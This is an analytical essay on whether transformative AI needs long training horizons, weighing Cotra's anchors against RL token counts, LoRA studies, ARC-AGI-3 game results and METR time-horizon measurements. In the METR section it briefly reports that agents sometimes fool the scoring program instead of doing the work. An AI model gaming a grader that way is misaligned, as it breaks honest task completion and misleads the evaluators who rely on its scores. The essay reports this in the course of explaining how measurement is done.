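Olmo 3 reports most of these figures. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 18.7 billion RL tokens in episodes averaging over 10,000 tokens, so it was trained on at most about 1.9 million episodes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion pretraining tokens for the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models but no count of RL episodes, so the other rows combine that model's pretraining with assumed amounts of RL.

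| Training | Pretraining tokens | Episodes | Tokens per episode | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B reasoning model | 6 trillion | 1.9 million | 10,000 | 0.334 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4 with assumed RL | 33 trillion | 10 million | 100,000 | 0.343 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4 with as many RL tokens as pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 330 million | 100,000 | 0.67 seconds |

Reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's average horizon length by 0.3%. Even 330 million nine-hour episodes would only double it, and it would still be below the bottom of Cotra's short-horizon range.

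The formula would then put total compute at about twice that of pretraining, and the actual FLOP count would be only a little higher. The increase in GPU-hours could be much larger. If each RL token took nearly 30 times as much chip time as a pretraining token, as it did for Olmo 3, matching pretraining token for token would multiply total chip time by nearly 30. Using as much chip time for RL as for pretraining would only double the total, but would cover far fewer RL tokens than pretraining tokens. Cursor's 85% figure implies that total compute can reach almost seven times the base model's. All these factors are much smaller than the thousandfold steps between Cotra's ranges.

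This reply is weak because pretraining is so large that the average would be short even if the RL had taught the model nothing. The calculation therefore shows that developers have so far avoided Cotra's long-horizon compute requirements, but not that a transformative model could avoid them. It measures the compute developers chose to use on tasks they could build and grade. Whether a transformative model could be trained with as little compute depends on how many long episodes it needs.

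AI Futures Project argues that models do well when they get a huge number of examples and badly when they don't, and that nobody can provide huge numbers of long tasks. For instance, playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, and there aren't a billion video games. The time is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because at three tokens a second it comes to about 1.1e14 tokens, a little over three times as many as in DeepSeek-V4's pretraining. The shortage of games is harder to overcome, as the spending on environments suggests.

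The shortfall is larger for year-long episodes. The number of tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4 would cover only about 350,000 of them, and Cotra's formula requires nearly two billion times as many for a brain-sized model. No developer has reported training on episodes close to that long.

### How little RL changes in the network

If RL adds only a little to what a model learned in pretraining, a small number of parameters should be enough to store it. Researchers have tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, which is added to a large matrix in the model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest such adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

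In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that LoRA can match full training in RL. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that this held even for the smallest adapters. Much like Ord, Schulman explained that an episode provides only a few bits of information, so even a small adapter has room for everything the model learns.

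In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA adapters to memorise random tokens and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, about 130,000 parameters could hold the most that the AppWorld agent could have learned from its 259,200 results.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model with about 7 billion parameters on school maths problems, adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Training 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The researchers argue that imitation makes a model learn every detail of a solution, including irrelevant ones. In RL, they say, only the reward carries information about the task,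 and irrelevant differences between attempts cancel out over many samples.

Across six maths tests, some much harder than others, training only 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from training all of the model's parameters. Larger models also needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit. If this trend continues at much larger scales, it would count against the assumption that a larger model needs more long examples.

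*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that RL also changes only a small part of what the model writes, mostly at the few points where the original model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. The researchers trained adapters, with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the original model, to imitate a model that had already gone through RL. After training on just 100 problems, the adapters matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

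Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of what a small update could mean for the horizon. If the number of long data points depended only on the parameters that RL has to adjust, a million such parameters would need about 1e8 episodes. A brain-sized model in the original calculation needs 6.5e14, about six million times as many. At 100,000 tokens each, the 1e8 episodes would total 1e13 tokens, less than DeepSeek-V4's pretraining. This is only an illustration, because the formula describes networks trained from scratch.

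However, a small result can still take a lot of practice to find. Training Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers took three rounds of four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, or about 90,000 attempts in total. The problems were also short, with each attempt capped at 4,096 tokens, or 23 minutes, and the model could already solve most of them. They note that models of this family may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so RL may have needed to add unusually little.

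A model that can't already do something gets much less from RL. Tan and colleagues hid secret numbers in the answers to some training problems. Imitation stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none of it because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never got a reward for one. A long-range skill could have the same problem if it never appears in the model's attempts. By contrast, *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that RL improved both the average attempt and the best of several attempts at a problem. This suggests the agent learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more consistent on those it could already solve. Cursor updated all the model's parameters, so its results don't show whether a small adapter would have been enough for long coding tasks.

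### Feedback before the end of an episode

Developers can also shorten the horizon by giving feedback on parts of a long attempt. *psRL* (2026) describes a shift from treating a whole attempt as one example towards branching and step-by-step methods. In branching methods, the model continues from the same point in several ways. If one continuation succeeds and the others fail, the difference must come from something after the branch, so developers learn more about individual decisions.

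Splitting an attempt into steps can create a new problem: without a correction, the attempt's length affects how much the model learns from it. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the example of two attempts at the same household task in a text-based simulation, a success after 14 turns and a failure after 50. If the algorithm treats every turn as a separate example, the failure counts 50 times and the success 14 times, though each provides only one result.

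Cursor used more direct feedback for Composer 2.5. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of correct calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward, so the model may never learn to avoid it. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, which makes the model less likely to choose the wrong one. Training then adjusts the model, on that turn only, to behave the same way without the hint. This shortens the horizon for that lesson from the whole episode to one turn, but it requires knowing what the agent should have done. Cotra noted the same condition when she suggested rewarding individual actions. It is easy to meet for a missing tool but much harder for a design decision that causes trouble weeks later.

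DeepSeek used a related method on a larger scale for V4. It first used GRPO to train separate specialists in fields such as maths and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This second step replaced the RL stage that had combined these skills in its previous model. The new model writes its own attempts, and at every token the training algorithm compares its probabilities for all possible next tokens with the relevant specialist's. This method, called distillation, gives the model feedback on every token, as in pretraining. The specialists still had to learn from the results of whole attempts, so someone has to run the long episodes once, but other models can then acquire the skill without repeating them.

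## Whether models learn new tasks quickly without year-long training episodes

The case for year-long horizons assumes that a model becomes a fast learner only if its training episodes are long. The 2020 report includes a smaller example that is easier to check, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. AI systems have since done something close to this, and no developer has reported training them with episodes anywhere near a year long.

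### The video-game prediction

Cotra estimated that training this model, with its 3e9 parameters and one-hour horizon, would take about 2e25 FLOP. The formula requires about 6.5e10 data points for a model of that size. Each lasts an hour, so the model would have to play for more than seven million years to become as quick a learner as a person. By 2023 developers had used a similar amount of compute, about 2.1e25 FLOP, to train GPT-4. But they trained it to predict text, so it doesn't test the estimate directly.

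### Learning from the input

Training a model to predict text also teaches it some meta-learning, without anyone designing it to. Suppose a document lists twenty words, each followed by the same word in a code that moves every letter three places along the alphabet. The first coded word is nearly impossible to predict, but a model that works out the code from the first few can predict the rest. This lowers its loss, so gradient descent moves the parameters toward values that help the model work out patterns from earlier text. When a trained model uses this ability on a new document, which is called in-context learning, its parameters stay fixed, so what it learns lasts only while the document is in its input.

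In-context learning weakens the claim that it takes a long time to tell whether an adjustment made a model a better learner. In the coded list example, progress is visible by the third or fourth word, a few seconds into the document, and each later word provides another test.

GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known in 2020, but it demonstrated the ability mostly on the simple tasks that had left Cotra unconvinced. The model may have used the examples in its prompt to identify a task it could already do, rather than to learn a new one.

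A better test uses tasks that are new to the model. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, models with only pretraining still did poorly on them in March 2026. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had learned through RL to reason at length before answering. So pretraining alone left models weak at learning unfamiliar rules, and the training that helped used episodes of minutes or hours.

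The foundation suspects that later models also trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta, although its instructions included neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

### Training directly for fast learning

DeepMind used RL to train an agent directly to learn quickly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the agent, called the Adaptive Agent or AdA. It acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate more than 1e40 tasks. In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. It can create the cube by bringing two particular objects together, but combining the wrong objects destroys ones it needs. AdA can't see these rules, so it has to experiment.

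Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA remembers what happened. A training episode consists of one to six trials of the same task, so it lasts at most four minutes. The training algorithm counts reward across the whole episode, so it can reinforce an experiment that yields no reward in the first trial but leads to a quick solution in the second. This is meta-learning in Cotra's sense, but the episodes are much shorter than she expected a transformative model to need.

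AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, with no change to its parameters. The researchers also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The people first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. On most tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial at least as steeply as the people did. It also kept improving over 8 and 13 trials, though it had never trained with more than 6. Thirteen trials can last almost nine minutes, over twice as long as the longest training episode.

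AdA trained on little experience by the standard of Cotra's formula. It trained for 100 billion steps at 7.5 steps per second of play, or about 420 years of play. For a network with AdA's 353 million parameters, the formula requires about 1.2e10 data points. If each had lasted four minutes, AdA would have needed 89,000 years of play. It actually had about one second of play per data point.

This calculation is rough. AdA was still improving when training stopped, and it had a head start from imitating a smaller agent. DeepMind also chose tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, which made training much more efficient than choosing them at random. The whole run took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, which is at most about 2e22 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Cotra's estimate for the video-game model, though AdA learned a narrower ability and its tasks were shorter.

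AdA was weak on tasks unlike those it trained on. For example, it couldn't solve a puzzle that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA also learned new tasks better when it could draw on 25 billion training tasks rather than 200 million. Nobody knows how to produce that many different jobs the way a simulator can produce small puzzles.

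### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether general-purpose models can learn new games. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what these actions do, what the objects are and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Random play almost never makes progress after the first level. Leading models play 55 private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and use largely different mechanics.

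The score depends on how few actions the player takes. For each level it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed most levels or that it solved them wastefully.

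Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten finished all the levels, so an average person would score well below 100%. Successful attempts took about eight minutes.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
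| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for the November models are the best ones listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. Fable 5.2's 79% comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

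The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, this meant that in July GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, so it could see its earlier moves but not the reasons for them. OpenAI tried keeping the reasoning and summarising older material when the record got too long, which is also how the adapted setup works. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

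The number of actions is a better test of Cotra's premise than the number of games won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It reduced each game to a shorthand for the objects, rules and upcoming moves, and planned from that.

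Running Astra on the private games cost about $19,000, or $340 a game, whereas human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. But AlphaStar's 400,000 years of StarCraft were the evidence for a gap in experience, not money, and Astra closed the experience gap on these games.

These games are easier to learn than the ones Cotra had in mind, which take people hours. They are also turn-based, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. But models that learn them pass the lower bar of learning something that takes a person several minutes, which none had clearly done when Cotra wrote.

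They also don't confirm or refute her figure of 2e25 FLOP, because she was estimating the compute for a small model trained only for this purpose, and Astra is a general-purpose model. The ARC Prize competition offers a closer comparison, since its entrants build systems specifically for the games that must be able to run offline. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6%. In June the same team had won an interim prize with a small open model. ARC Prize (2026) explains that this model treats each game as a coding problem and plays by writing and running Python.

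### What developers have disclosed about the training

The leading companies haven't said how they trained these models to learn games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic didn't explain how Opus 5 scored 30.2%, when the previous record was 7.8%. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have paid people to label useful moves in similar puzzles, or used RL to reward exploring and discovering rules. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on the actual games.

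Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of interactive puzzles called Witness, found a smaller improvement. Opus 5 scored about the same as Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern looked like the result of training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the designers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on one odd game proves little, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

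Models already had some of this ability before any such training. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the models' parameters unchanged and changed only the procedure the models followed. The model had to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%.

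That result should be discounted because people who design such a method can study the public games first, and the method can transfer badly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a method researchers at Duke University had built around three of the games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

If the sceptics are right that the companies trained their models on thousands of similar games, the models are less general learners than their scores suggest, which matters for a forecast about learning arbitrary jobs. But a practice game that takes a person eight minutes is a short training episode, so the models would still have become fast learners of new games without long horizons. The objection therefore gives little support to the view that models need year-long training episodes to learn new tasks quickly.

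### Learning on the job over months

A more serious objection is that learning a game in eight minutes has little to do with becoming good at a job. The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued this in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build context, examine their failures and find small improvements as they practise. A language model may learn a user's preferences during a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

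Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one. No student will play well just from reading the instructions, however good they get.

Instructions do work for some skills. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, had an agent based on GPT-5.6 write manuals for other agents. Using them, the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96% on the public games. This is very close to Patel's music lesson, except that the rules of a grid game fit on a page, unlike a feel for the saxophone. Whether an office job is more like the game or the saxophone probably varies a lot. An employee can write down how a client likes reports formatted, but may struggle to explain how they know that a project is going wrong.

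Months of work also produce far more material than a model can process at once. A year of experience would fill about 95 inputs of a million tokens each. A model that relies on summaries has to discard about 99% of the year and correctly predict what it will need later. Cursor already trains its agents to write their own summaries, but only within single coding tasks.

Developers could instead train the experience into the model's parameters. Ordinary gradient descent would need many examples of each lesson, which is the inefficiency Cotra started from. Cursor has a method for training a model to act without a hint as it would have acted with one. This might avoid the problem, because a model could use its own notes as the hint and receive feedback on every token. It is not yet known whether this would work for a month of varied experience without damaging what the model already knows.

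There is little evidence that models improve with long practice. They struggled with the board game that Epoch AI described, and GPT-6 Astra's impressive results come from games that end within minutes.

If models do fail to learn over months, there are two possible explanations. The first, which supports long horizons, is that people can learn this way because natural selection trained their ancestors on long tasks. AI Futures Project makes a version of this argument, giving humans a head start of hundreds of millions of years in pursuits such as finding mates and avoiding predators. The second is that the software around the model discards most of what it learns. OpenAI's July experiment distinguished between the two explanations over the length of a game. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn went away once it could keep its reasoning, with no further training.

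It is hard to say how far that result extends. AdA's learning carried over to sessions about twice as long as its longest training episode, but a year is about 1,000 times as long as the nine-hour episodes in current agent training. A direct test would give the same unfamiliar job to a model with a working memory and to a new employee, and compare how much each had improved after several months.

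## How long a task AI agents can complete, and what that says about training

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. GPT-4's time horizon, in 2023, was under four minutes. By late 2026 the best models had reached about a working week. The time horizon describes what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience training needs for each signal. The two sound similar, and people have used METR's measure as evidence about which of Cotra's anchors is right.

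### Timing people and running agents

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have not seen the project before, so they are slower than someone who already knows the code. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

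The agents get the same instructions. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each agent attempts every task six times, and METR's staff then look for runs in which the agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the work. They fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a person needs. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*.

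Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Those lengths are four doublings apart, and the curve is symmetrical, so it passes through 50% after two doublings. The agent's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter on the tasks it completes. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Solving 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

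### From minutes to a working week

METR's March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Models at the time nearly always finished tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but finished fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days. For models released since 2023 it was 131 days, or about 4.3 months (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), compared with 165 days on the old suite. Most of the difference came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper.

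| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR. The other figures come from the January release. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

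METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The updated suite adds much longer tasks than the old one.

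A rough check suggests that the one-week horizon is in line with the earlier trend. Going from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to a 40-hour work week in September 2026 takes 9.4 doublings in 42 months, or one every 4.5 months. The published doubling times still imply very different growth over a year. Doubling every 7 months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, every 4.3 months by about 7, and every 3.6 months by about 10.

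### What the measurements leave uncertain

Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January suite, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Long tasks are also few, so when a model solves most of them, there is little evidence of where its limit is. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Cotra didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally either.

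The growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the estimate of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the estimates of how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that stretches all the human times equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. Errors that differ between short and long tasks can change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this.

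Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing the relationship between time and difficulty to be curved. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look like the same tenfold jump on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did.

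Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond the longest tasks in the suite. There may be another range where longer tasks are barely harder. In that range, a small improvement in a model would look like a leap from completing tasks that take days to completing tasks that take weeks.

Time horizons also depend on what kinds of work the tasks represent. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs. AI companies train on such work directly, probably for reasons unrelated to METR, so the chart follows the skills that get the most training. *Exploring the capabilities spike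 with METR's time horizon* cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's description of agents as strongest on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. After using GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties, the author became somewhat more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can explain the pattern.

METR doesn't present its tasks as ordinary work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80%-success horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16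 minutes for OpenAI. METR-style estimates for the same models are 41 and 33 times longer. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

Naam's ratios are less reliable than they look. METR hadn't tested those models directly, so the METR-style estimates were converted from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given, such as those that need a file the agent can't access. If a fifth of the tasks were like that, an agent that did everything else perfectly would only just reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Still, other evidence supports his argument. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard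 Epoch expects of an employee.

So the figure of a week is best read as a week of self-contained, checkable software work by somebody new to the project, which is still far longer than it takes to complete a sentence.

### Task length and training horizon

METR mentions Cotra's 2020 report in a footnote to the March 2025 announcement as prior work that explored a similar idea. Of METR's horizon and Cotra's, one can be long while the other is short, but they are easy to confuse because both are lengths of time and both are supposed to matter for how soon AI becomes transformative.

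OpenAI Five learned Dota by counting rewards up to 14 minutes ahead, but it couldn't have completed any task in METR's suite. GPT-4 spent almost all of its training predicting the next token, which takes a person about a third of a second to read. But it could complete half of the tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes, over 600 times as long.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. This would follow if no model could complete tasks longer than the experiences it had learned from, but GPT-4 already could. Later models practiced on long tasks, but in the training runs with published figures, this practice was such a small part of training that the average horizon stayed at about a third of a second. If a model trained that way completes a task that takes a person a day, that is evidence for the short-horizon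 anchor, because an effective horizon of less than a second was enough to produce the ability.

It is fairly weak evidence, though, because the average would be just as short if the long episodes had been necessary. The anchor is also about transformative models, and a model can finish day-long software tasks without being transformative. The anchor predicts that about 1e31 FLOP should be enough to train a transformative model. The largest runs of 2026 used thousands of times less, so the lack of a transformed economy so far doesn't count against the anchor either.

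The published figures count against the idea that a model's training horizon has to grow in step with the length of the tasks it can do. Task length grew by a factor of about 690 between GPT-4 and a model with a horizon of a week, so training would have had to shift towards long experiences by a factor of hundreds. The figures show almost no shift in the average. Total compute doesn't refute the idea, however. Under Cotra's formula, training a model of the same size would take 690 times as much compute, and the largest pretraining runs of 2026 used about 62 times as much as GPT-4, but better algorithms could easily have made up the remaining factor of 11.

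### Explanations for the growth

If the average training signal has stayed so short, something else must explain why agents can do longer tasks. One possibility is that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. A model that gets better at reading code, forming hypotheses and noticing contradictions would then get better at tasks of any length that use those skills. On this view, the horizon should rise with general ability, even when training includes no long tasks.

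The years before 2024 fit this well. Developers spent nearly all their compute on text prediction, yet the horizon still doubled every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian's results also fit. They gave each model a single ability score based on which tasks it solved, without converting the score into time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. A general ability seems to account for most of what the chart measures, although that ability could come partly from training on long episodes.

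Reinforcement learning on longer tasks is the most popular explanation for the faster growth in time horizons that followed. If it is correct, growth should have sped up from about 2024, mainly on work that a program can grade. The timing fits, since METR's January suite gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, less than half the figure for the whole period. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time of 3.6 months does not show a slowdown yet.

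The coding benchmark MirrorCode provides a second piece of evidence for RL. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike*, METR speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks because it provides a precise specification that a program can check, or because companies already train on similar tasks.

If RL on long tasks is what matters, the 50% time horizon might follow the length of the training episodes. Forty hours at three tokens a second is 432,000 tokens, and developers already train on episodes of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The comparison is loose, but it means that a week-long time horizon needn't show any generalisation from short tasks to long ones. It would then suggest that ability at long tasks needs training experiences of hours or days, which is Cotra's medium range, but it would not support horizons of a year.

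### Reliability that compounds

The growth could also come from agents making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the agent gets each right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. It succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Success on each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
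|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of the task it can complete. If each step takes a person one minute, an agent that improves from 99% to 99.99% accuracy per step goes from completing tasks of about an hour to completing tasks of nearly three working weeks. On a test of single steps, the same agent gains less than one percentage point. This would explain how steady, unremarkable progress on short problems could produce exponential growth on METR's chart. It also matches METR's observation in March 2025 that agents seemed to fail more often at stringing many steps together than from lacking the skill for single steps.

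In 2025 Toby Ord noticed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's original data well. An agent then has a half-life, with a 50% chance of success on a task of that length and 25% on a task twice as long. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would mean an 18% chance of failing in each minute of human work, and a horizon of 40 hours would mean about 0.03%. If the chance of failure is constant, the 80% time horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is slightly less, at about a quarter (15 minutes compared with an hour).

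Results from repeated runs are harder to reconcile with this account, at least in its simplest form. If every task at an agent's horizon were a fair coin toss, six runs of the same task would all agree only 3% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent. For most tasks, then, the outcome depends on whether the model can do that particular task rather than on luck during the run, and a model that lacks a needed skill won't succeed by being more careful.

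Later fits to the data suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, so in 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that they probably have no constant half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the harder half of tasks of each length and 10 hours on the easier half. It will complete 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its success rate falls steeply and then levels off because it fails nearly all the hard tasks within the first hour. This makes it look as if the agent stops making mistakes once it has worked for a while.

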